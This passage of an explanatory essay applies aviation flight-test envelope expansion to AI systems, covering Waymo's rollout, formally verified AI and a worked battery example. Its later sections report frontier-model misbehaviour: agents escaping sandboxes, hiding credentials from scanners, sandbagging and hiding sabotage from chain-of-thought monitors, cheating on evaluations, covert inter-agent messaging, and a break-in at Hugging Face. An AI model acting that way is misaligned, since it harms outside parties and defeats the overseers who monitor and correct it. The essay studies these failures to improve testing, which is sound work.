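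A monitor can detect Mach 0.45 easily because speed is one of the quantities that define the range. Kaakai and colleagues also describe two kinds of bad data that look normal. In the first, a scaling error might turn an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, and the model would then give a response suited to the wrong height. An independent altitude measurement could reveal the error. The second kind arises when the description of the range leaves out something important, such as air temperature. On an unusually warm day, the speed and altitude may both be within their limits, but the model's response may be wrong for that temperature.

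A monitor that checks only speed and altitude cannot detect that temperature is missing from the range. If the engineers had known that temperature mattered, they would have included it. A monitor may still detect the effect if the model produces an impossible output, but it would miss a wrong answer that is plausible. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want engineers to study unusual data from service and revise the range. If the system is safety-critical, the engineers should probably restrict its use until they have revised the range.

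### How Waymo added cities, motorways and weather

The operating range of a driverless taxi includes streets, speed limits, weather and local traffic laws. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has usually extended this range by first sending cars into a new area with a trained person at the wheel. It then offers driverless rides to its own employees, and finally to the public.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In San Francisco, employees began riding without a driver in March 2022, and the service opened to everyone in June 2024. Los Angeles followed that November, Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and Miami in January 2026. The company treated motorways as a separate step. Employees began taking driverless motorway rides in Phoenix in January 2024, and the public could take them in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles from November 2025.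 Waymo said dangerous events are rarer on motorways, so ordinary driving provides fewer examples to learn from. It used test tracks and simulations to make up for this.

Waymo was sometimes legally allowed to do more than it offered. In 2021 California allowed it to carry paying passengers, with a safety driver, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph and in rain or light fog. Waymo waited four more years before it offered driverless motorway rides to the public. It began driving in snow with people at the wheel, in places such as northern Michigan.

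California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. Waymo's 2020 account of its safety process lists hazard analysis, simulations, staged encounters on test tracks and supervised driving on public roads among the evidence for a release. It does not give the numerical thresholds for approving a new city or software version, so outsiders can't tell whether those thresholds have stayed fixed, as a flight tester's stop criteria should.

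Waymo's safety record is strong on the roads it has already driven. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The comparison left out motorways and could not show how the cars would behave in situations that were rare in those miles, several of which caused problems in 2025 and 2026.

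In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because it could fail to avoid chains, gates and similar barriers. The cars had hit such objects at least 16 times between 2022 and 2024, without injuring anyone. Waymo had already installed a fix.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because the cars could pass school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while buses were loading and unloading, and said the company refused. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. In a flight test, a fault that returns after a correction would normally halt the expansion, at least in the conditions where the fault occurs.

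A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed another weakness. Waymo's cars could treat unlit traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that some waited in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said it had introduced these checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. Its cars had passed individual dark traffic lights before, but the number that might need help at once had grown with the fleet. A larger fleet is therefore a new test condition, though it is easy to overlook when adding cars to a city.

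### Safe movements and wrong decisions

A monitor that checked only speed and distance would not have stopped the cars from passing the school buses, because a car can pass a bus slowly, with plenty of space around it, and still put a child in danger. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have to detect the bus and its signals and apply the relevant law.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal investigators said they would examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a road near a school at drop-off time. The car may have braked as well as it physically could, but 17 mph might have been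 too fast for that road at that time.

Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, propose separate checks for decisions made by language and image models. In their example, a drone searching for missing people finds a pair of broken glasses, and the models suggest where to search next. A flight monitor can keep the drone away from trees and inside its permitted area, but it can't check whether the suggested place makes sense.

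Their "cognition envelope" calculates how likely the missing person is to be there. It estimates how far the person could have walked over the terrain since they were last seen, and whether people tend to follow nearby features such as paths and shorelines. A simpler check estimates the time and battery power the search would need. If either check fails, the system refers the decision to a human. The researchers keep these checks outside the AI because a model that reviews its own plan may repeat the mistake that produced it.

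This works best when someone can describe a good decision in advance. Search teams have data on how far lost people walk, but there is no such simple measure for a dogfight or a busy school street. The check can also be wrong. If the missing person got a lift, the search system would reject the correct place because it seemed too far to walk.

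## How could the operating range of a verified AI system be extended by this method?

Most AI systems that have flown aircraft or driven cars had no proof of safety, so their developers relied on monitors and backups. The owner of a formally verified system knows which conditions its proof covers and can use flight-test methods to go beyond them deliberately. Tests within those conditions serve a different purpose from tests outside them.

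### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It argues that testing alone can't provide this guarantee, because testers see only the cases they try. For example, evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

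Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part. World models range from black-box simulators to models that experts have fully audited, and verifiers range from a few improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to check. They think a strong guarantee needs one of the top three of their eleven levels of verification, which takes a lot of work to reach even for simple software.

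Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. A world model can also include uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in any one time step. A system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 0.001, this lower bound is almost 98 per cent for 24 hours but only about 49 per cent for 30 days.

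Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verified system could operate for a fixed period, then shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves another. They also want checks during operation for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup, since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. In their driving example, the backup keeps to a smaller core specification when the car leaves the modelled scenarios. Their paper deals mainly with retreating from the limits of the verified range rather than extending that range.

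The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to build verified AI systems. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a planned "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. The plan included a demonstration in an area such as balancing an electricity grid. A high-performance controller would have a backup with guarantees for a wider variety of situations.

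ARIA has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI models because AI models had improved faster than expected, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

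ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity first, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the web page of its £59 million programme. Existing projects on physical systems were to run to completion, and the programme ends in late 2027. There is some evidence that verified software holds up in practice, though software is easier to model than a power grid or a street. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

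Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. Envelope expansion is a way to check the assumptions.

### A declared envelope for AI

In *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023), O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, argued for using envelope expansion in AI. He suggested that testers start with the conditions they trust most, as they do with aircraft, and that software enforce the resulting limits or at least warn people who cross them.

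O'Connor also gave reasons why the comparison might fail. An AI system's envelope may have more dimensions than an aircraft's, and it may keep changing if the system goes on learning. The same input can produce different outputs, so a system can misbehave well inside its limits. Software companies tolerate more risk than flight testers because they can fix a program quickly and software failures have rarely killed anyone. He did not know whether AI is inherently hard to analyse or whether the field lacks aviation's instruments and experience.

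His article is an opinion piece with no worked example, and it does not explain how testers would choose their starting point. Flight testers choose theirs from design calculations. Most AI systems have no such calculations, but a formally verified system does, so it is a better candidate for this method than AI in general.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar idea for AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds that agents weaken the assumptions behind them, such as that a system stays the same after its tests. It concludes that the evidence can't support broad claims about how such an agent will behave. The evidence might support a narrower claim about a declared envelope, meaning a particular role, such as advising or planning,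 under stated assumptions. Testers would sample scenarios from that envelope.

The idea comes from automated driving, and Richard and colleagues see two obstacles to transferring it to military use. A carmaker can list road types, weather and speeds in advance, but the conditions of a military operation are hard to list this way. Military operations also involve an enemy who is trying to mislead the system. The researchers suggest adding a few precise rules, such as which actions need prior authorisation, and a checker that blocks any action that breaks them. These rules come closer to a verified range, but they cover only what someone can state exactly.

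### What a step can test

Inside the verified range, the proof has already established that the system meets its specification in the world model, so further tests there are useful for checking whether the world model is accurate. When the warehouse robot from the earlier example brakes on a dry floor, engineers learn whether the real brakes match the figure in the proof.

The proof does not apply outside the verified range, so a good result there shows only that nothing went wrong in that trial. The owner can first extend the proof by running the verifier with wider limits, then test the world model in the new region step by step. If the verifier can't find a proof, the owner can run the trial with a fallback that has its own proof. That proof must cover the new region without depending on the system under test, and the fallback must be able to handle any state the system can reach before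 a monitor reacts. Without an extended proof or a proven fallback, the trial's safety depends on luck, even if the team keeps careful records.

The other parts of flight testing also have counterparts:

| Flight testing | Verified AI system | Who proposes the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Design envelope | Range for which the verifier has found a proof | Inference |
| Demonstrated envelope | Conditions in which measurements have matched the world model | Inference |
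| Operational envelope | Role and conditions in which people may use the system | O'Connor; Richard and colleagues |
| First test points | Conditions in which the model is most reliable | O'Connor, for AI in general |
| Telemetry | Checks during operation that the world model still holds | Dalrymple and colleagues |
| Stop criterion | Limit, fixed before the step, at which the fallback takes over | Dalrymple and colleagues for the fallback; inference for the fixed limit |
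| Model correlation | Comparison of prediction and measurement before the next step | Inference |
| Time at a test point | Limited period of operation, renewable after another verification | Dalrymple and colleagues |
| Control of changes to the aircraft | Frozen copy for comparison, and new approval after changes | Richard and colleagues |
| Safety review board | Group of stakeholders that decides whether to deploy | Dalrymple |

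The entries marked "inference" apply flight practice to verified systems, and none of these papers proposes them in this form. They matter most for extending the operating range because they determine when the owner may take the next step.

An aircraft's operating limits normally include a margin, but a proof has none unless engineers add one. For example, an owner who wants to run a system at 100 units of load could ask for a proof that covers loads up to 105.

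### From 80 to 100 megawatts

Grid batteries are a realistic case for this method. An ARIA project aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, grid operators cannot adopt the kind of learned control that could do this because it lacks safety guarantees. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* says that today's grid automation follows preset rules and that operators are right to be conservative.

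Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has a 500-megawatt-hour battery and a neural network decides when to charge and discharge it. Engineers have proved that no cell gets hotter than 45°C if four conditions hold:

- Power stays at or below 80 megawatts (MW).
- Demand stays within 5 per cent of the forecast. This matters because the network cools the cells before an expected peak.
- The cells start at 25°C or below.
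- The run lasts no longer than 24 hours.

Demand is growing, and the operator wants 100 MW.

The world model assumes that coolant reaches the cells at 18°C and that their temperature rises above this with the square of the power, P:

T = 18 + 0.002P²

The team first runs the verifier with higher limits. The verifier finds a proof up to 90 MW but none beyond that. The steps to 85 and 90 MW will therefore test the world model, and the steps to 95 and 100 MW will need a fallback.

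The fallback is a simple program that reduces power to zero over 15 minutes. Its proof uses no forecast and assumes the cooling has failed completely. Even then, the cells warm by at most 0.1°C a minute, or 1.5°C before the power reaches zero. If the fallback takes over at 42°C, the cells stay at or below 43.5°C, which leaves a margin of 1.5°C for sensor errors. A sudden loss of power could harm the city, so the operator keeps a gas plant ready during the trials.

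Before the first step, the team runs the battery at 80 MW on ten busy days and finds that the peak temperature varies by about 0.3°C. It then sets the stop criteria. The fallback takes over if any cell reaches 42°C, the coolant goes above 20°C, demand differs from the forecast by more than 4 per cent, or temperature data stop arriving. The team will not take the next step if the peak differs from the prediction by more than 1°C in either direction, or if anything remains unexplained. Each step lasts 24 hours.

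| Step | Protection | Predicted peak | Measured peak | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | Proof | 30.8°C | 30.9°C | Continue |
| 85 MW | Extended proof | 32.5°C | 32.7°C | Continue |
| 90 MW | Extended proof | 34.2°C | 35.6°C | Halt |
| 85 MW, discharged further | New proof with corrected model | 33.7°C | 33.6°C | Continue |
| 95 MW | Fallback | 37.6°C | 37.5°C | Continue |
| 100 MW | Fallback | 39.7°C | 39.9°C | Approve |

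At 90 MW, the cells peak more than 6°C below the temperature at which the fallback would take over, but 1.4°C above the prediction, so the team halts.

Engineers find that the battery ran down to 140 megawatt-hours (MWh) on that step, lower than on earlier steps. At that level its voltage was about 4 per cent lower, so it had to supply about 4 per cent more current for the same power and produced about 8.5 per cent more heat. They correct the model and add a condition that stored energy must not fall below 140 MWh. They then have to rerun the verifier for the whole range, including the original 80 MW, because the old proof used the same mistaken assumption.

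Before going on to 95 MW, the team checks the corrected model at 85 MW with the battery discharged to 140 MWh, a condition the team did not use to correct the model.

The final decision goes into a record:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Power limit rises from 80 to 100 MW |
| Conditions | Demand within 5 per cent of forecast; at least 140 MWh stored; cells at 25°C or below at the start |
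| Length of run | 24 hours, renewable every morning |
| Basis | Proof up to 90 MW; verified fallback above that |
| Versions | Digital fingerprints of the network and fallback; original and corrected world models |
| Evidence | Every prediction and measurement, including the halt at 90 MW and its explanation |
| Approval | Named engineer outside the project, and the grid operator |
| Approval lapses | After a year, or when anyone changes the network, cells or cooling |

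A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if the file does. It addresses Ammann's point that outsiders need a reason to believe that a proof belongs to the system in front of them and not to another.

### A harm on the fourth day

The record contains a mistake that none of the steps revealed. The battery's chillers cool a large tank of water, which supplies coolant during peaks and recovers its reserve overnight. On a busy day, the battery produces an average of 0.0001P² MW of heat, where P is the power limit in megawatts. That is 0.64 MW at a limit of 80 MW and 1.0 MW at 100 MW, but the chillers can remove only 0.9 MW.

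At 100 MW, the tank therefore loses 2.4 MWh of its cooling reserve every day. It starts with 7.2 MWh more than a busy day needs. This surplus is gone after 72 hours, so the tank runs out during the peak on the fourth evening.

For three days, the coolant arrives at 18°C, as assumed in the world model, and the cells stay close to their predicted temperature. On the fourth evening, the coolant warms past 20°C and the fallback cuts the power. No cell overheats, because the fallback's proof did not rely on cooling. But the trials are over and the gas plant is no longer on standby, so part of the city has a blackout.

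The daily renewal was supposed to prevent this. If every day's run that starts in a set of states S also ends in S, a proof for one day covers any number of days, because the next run also starts in S. The engineers had shown that this condition held for the temperature of the battery's cells, which was back below 25°C every morning. But their model left out the tank's reserve, which fell from one day to the next.

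A longer hold would have helped. When a quantity approaches a new steady value with a time constant τ, the share of the change visible after time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ). If τ is 72 hours, a team would see only 28 per cent of the change in a 24-hour test and would need nine days to see 95 per cent. A team should therefore base the length of a step on the slowest process that could matter, and if it knows of no slow process, it should look for one before choosing a short hold.

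Even a long hold can miss a steady loss. At 95 MW, the battery produces 0.9025 MW of heat, only slightly more than the chillers can remove. The tank would lose 0.06 MWh a day, so its surplus would last 120 days. A test team is unlikely to wait that long, and would do better to list everything the system gradually fills up or uses up and check whether each quantity returns to its starting value. At 100 MW, a gauge on the tank would have shown the loss on the first day. At 95 MW, the daily loss might be too small to measure, but comparing the heat produced with the chillers' capacity would reveal it.

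Once the team understands the tank, it can approve a pattern of use. Two days at 100 MW take 4.8 MWh from the reserve, and a day at 80 MW restores up to 6.2 MWh. The operator could therefore run the battery at 100 MW for two busy days and then at 80 MW for one. If the team does not understand the cause, it should approve no run longer than the longest it has tested.

### Many dimensions and no order of difficulty

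The battery team can put its steps in order because more power means more heat. O'Connor's concern about dimensions is more serious for a system that answers questions or does office work. Nobody can say how many steps a tax question in Welsh is beyond a legal question in English, and without an order, a team can't tell whether its next step is small.

A proof helps when a system's operating range has too many dimensions to test every combination, because it covers all the combinations inside its range. It can even account for people whose behaviour is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could contain a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for each one. The team can then concentrate its tests on the assumptions it trusts least. However, a wide set of behaviours makes the proof harder to find and may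 force the system to be very cautious.

A team can also order the steps by what the system can do. An office agent might first only read files, then draft changes for a person to approve, then make changes that are easy to undo. This limits the damage at each stage, but it doesn't show that the agent will behave at the next stage as it did at the last. For a general-purpose agent without a world model, this may be the best order available, although the agent has no verified range to extend.

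### Abrupt changes and irreversible harm

An AI system's behaviour can change suddenly, as damping can near the flutter speed. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately. When the attacker used them together, the pair produced unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. A team might have regarded adding the second model as a small step.

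Safe-set algorithms such as SafeOpt must assume a limit on how fast results can change between tests. A verifier doesn't need that assumption, because it checks the whole region between two steps. If the battery's world model had included the tank, a verifier could have found that the reserve starts to shrink just below 95 MW. If the cause of a sudden change is missing from the model, the fallback has to work without anyone knowing what has gone wrong. The battery's fallback could do this because it assumed the worst about the cooling and had 15 minutes to act. Such a fallback would be much harder to build for a system that can do serious damage in a second.

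Expanding the operating range in small steps limits harm only if the harm grows with the size of the step. Some harm also can't be undone, even if the fallback reacts quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues list an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA among their possible applications. Letting it approve ten orders a day instead of a thousand makes a mistake less likely, but approving one dangerous order might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

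The team can start with a trial in which the system takes no irreversible action. The system could screen real orders while human reviewers continue to make the decisions, and engineers could compare its results with theirs. At some point, however, the system would have to decide alone. If the worst possible result of its first decision is unacceptable, even a single decision is too large a first step. The owner then has to rely on the proof, keep the human reviewers or leave the range as it is.

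### Changes between steps

If the supplier retrains the battery's neural network after the 90 MW step, the verifier has to run again because the proof applied to the old network. Dalrymple and colleagues predict that this will take little effort once good specifications and tools exist.

Measurements of the battery are easier to keep when the network is replaced. How warm the cells get at 90 MW is a fact about the battery, and it stays useful as long as the new network doesn't take the battery into conditions that the old one avoided. The old network's reaction to a bad forecast is poor evidence about the new one. A separate world model lets the team keep the evidence about the battery and discard the evidence about the old network.

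An agent with memory can change without retraining. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly giving it and the current version the same sample of live inputs. A large enough difference between their responses could lead to a new approval process. The team first has to know how much the agent varies when nothing has changed, because success rates on the same task can differ substantially between runs. The battery team spent ten days at 80 MW to measure this kind of normal variation.

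### A specification that every step satisfies

The battery's specification covers only the temperature of the cells. Every step up to 100 MW satisfies it, and would do so even if the extra power wore out the cells twice as fast or the cooling fans kept the neighbours awake. Adding more steps would not reveal these problems if the team judged each step only by the specification. It could make things worse, because a longer record of success gives people more confidence.

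A capable system can also find gaps that a less capable one would miss. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which normally tracks harm may stop doing so when a system optimises for that measure. If only one battery rack in ten had temperature sensors, a network trained to keep the readings low might learn to shift load onto the nine without sensors.

The team can guard against this by measuring things the specification leaves out, such as cell wear, noise and the voltage in nearby streets, and stopping if any of them changes without explanation. Some problems would then appear at 85 MW, while they are still small. The team could add them to the specification and ask for a new proof before going on. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to propose specifications and to find cases where two versions disagree.

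Extending an AI system's operating range in steps can't reveal a harm that nobody measures, and a system that recognises when it is being tested might pass every step and behave differently afterwards.

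## Do developers of frontier AI models extend their use in this way?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody has formally verified one, so developers have no verified range and can't extend a proof as the battery team did. Only the testing discipline can be compared: small steps, good measurements, limits fixed in advance, and predictions checked against results. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a good deal about its testing in 2026, partly because some of that testing had gone wrong.

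### Steps in access and running time

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in the model. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that level on 1 September and set out OpenAI's plan for access. A small group of testers would be the first to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, followed by more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses such work. OpenAI also began with tighter safeguards than it wanted in the long run. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), these safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

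These steps control who uses the model and for what, but the model itself was a large jump from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. It was also harder to trick into helping with attacks, refusing 91.5 per cent of such requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI has other filters for requests that the model fails to refuse.

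A developer can't decide exactly how capable the next round of training will make a model, as a pilot can decide to fly 10 knots faster, but it can train on a smaller scale first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it studied smaller runs. This is close to a flight-test build-up. The large run restarted on 28 August.

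Running time is another variable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the task's instructions said to post the results on a public website, but a user told the model to post them only on an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, so that it could post them publicly. In another test, it disguised a security credential so that a scanner would not recognise it. Each action could look acceptable on its own, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour.

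OpenAI paused internal use, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and restored limited access. This closely resembles a flight-test halt, but a flight tester would want stronger evidence before resuming. The replay used a small set of situations that OpenAI already knew about, and testing the model in an untried situation would have been a better check.

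The new safeguards also missed some actions, all of which OpenAI rated low severity. In one, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. The damage would probably have been limited to that machine, but a rating based on the potential damage might have been higher.

On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) OpenAI documented this extension of the model's use, but it extended running time, the variable that had exposed the earlier model's problems.

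### Instruments at the end of their scale

METR, an independent research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

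METR (2026) ran into a second problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting information about hidden tests. The result depended mainly on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
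| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement, but it still concluded from the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that Sol was not far beyond other models. That conclusion may be right, but reaching it this way resembles extending a damping curve after the sensor has stopped giving good data. The choice of analysis also matters more near the edge of the measurable range. A correction that METR (2026) had made in March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected older ones less.

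In a flight test, a gauge at the end of its scale would be a reason not to go further. However, METR's test measures capability, not safe behaviour, and developers have other measures. OpenAI had a similar problem when Astra scored 100 per cent on a hacking benchmark. It did what a flight tester would do and replaced the benchmark, building a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also asked experts to test the model against well-protected software.

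OpenAI also relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This method became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage.

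OpenAI points out that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions overall. It released Astra knowing that the monitoring was less reliable, but extended that monitoring to all uses in which the model operates tools. Under a flight-test card, the crew would instead end the manoeuvre if the data were doubtful.

### Thresholds and stops

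Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI can continue work on a model that reaches this level, but it must add stronger safeguards and then judge whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released Astra two days after confirming the level. The threshold is therefore more like a rule that aircraft need extra equipment above a certain altitude than like the 80 per cent load limit on the test card. OpenAI did apply the threshold cautiously, imposing the stricter requirements as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level.

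The company's pauses come closer to halting an expansion. In the summer of 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems. When it announced this on 18 August, many Astra workloads had yet to meet the new standard. It also acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its current framework, which suggests that it paused in response to events and not because it had reached a limit written down beforehand.

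One rule that resulted from the pause is a proper stop criterion. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As in flight testing, the burden of proof is on the people who want to continue.

It may be too slow, though. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so a pause could come an hour after that first sign. During the incident described below, one agent gave others a deadline of only six minutes. The monitor on the public version of Astra can stop a task automatically.

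Anthropic, another leading developer, used to have a broader rule, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. But a rival manufacturer's progress has no bearing on whether a wing can take another 5 per cent of load, and a limit that changes with the competition doesn't measure the safety of the model.

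The clearest stop came later in the year. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had praised the previous version for staying within scope. Good results for one version are evidently weak evidence about the next, even for a point release.

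### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

In many of the training experiments and tests, OpenAI gave agents no internet access and no permitted way to communicate with one another. But the agents could use a shared service for installing software, and they used it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

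| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for others | |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handle the July outage don't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to the board | On-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
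| 4 to 8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage | Security staff remove exposed credentials and rebuild the service; testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the board | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and identifies its own role the next day |

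The entry for 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI had paused the tests that day until it understood the agents' behaviour, the pause would have begun two weeks before the break-in. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The limits were sensible, but breaking one did not automatically end the test. On the invented test card for the jet, anything unexplained ends the manoeuvre. In this case, the on-call staff had to decide during the test whether an unplanned message board was a serious problem. In early July, the security team repaired the service without understanding why agents were using it that way. The repair did not change the agents, and they were back on the internet the day the rebuilt service was ready.

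OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to see what the models could do. Bell had removed an automatic protection from the 525 helicopter for a similar reason. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Its most thorough monitoring covered internal use and major training runs, but not every test in which a model could use tools. Giving trusted customers access first does not protect against harm that happens before any customer has access.

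The agents also had no good way to stop. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. A flight-test point includes a recovery, but a persistent agent that failed one of these tasks could only try something else.

Earlier data had also contained a warning. During a training run for the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased, and training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI found this later, using monitors it had improved after the incident, so it might have missed the pattern at the time.

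Someone outside OpenAI noticed part of the problem first. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned they had already been cancelled. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Axios reports that in a separate test on 19 July, another internal model from the same family created an administrator credential for itself, using material earlier agents had left behind.

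### Forecasting behaviour before release

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method resembles model correlation. OpenAI describes it briefly in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove the last answer, and have the new model write its own. An automated grader checks each new answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. If 10 answers in 100,000 show a particular fault, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. Once the model is in use, the same grader measures the real rate.

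Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The Decoder reported that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92 per cent of the time. In the paper by Williams and colleagues, this is the share of cases in which the simulation correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common. It counts only faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only the kinds of forbidden content for which OpenAI had an older test to compare. The older test scored 54 per cent. For all the tracked faults, the simulation scored 84 per cent. The 92 per cent probably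 rests on 27 cases at most, because there were nine kinds of forbidden content and the rate forecasts covered three releases.

A more serious limitation is that nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so a team can't tell whether the 92 per cent applies to its forecast.

The method also did less well when compared with simply assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, and its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed much the same. The simulation seems useful for spotting large changes but seems to add noise when there are none.

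The GPT-5.4 forecasts also differed somewhat from the entry on a test card. The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, but the method included a change made after the model's release. The forecasts for the two earlier releases were entirely retrospective.

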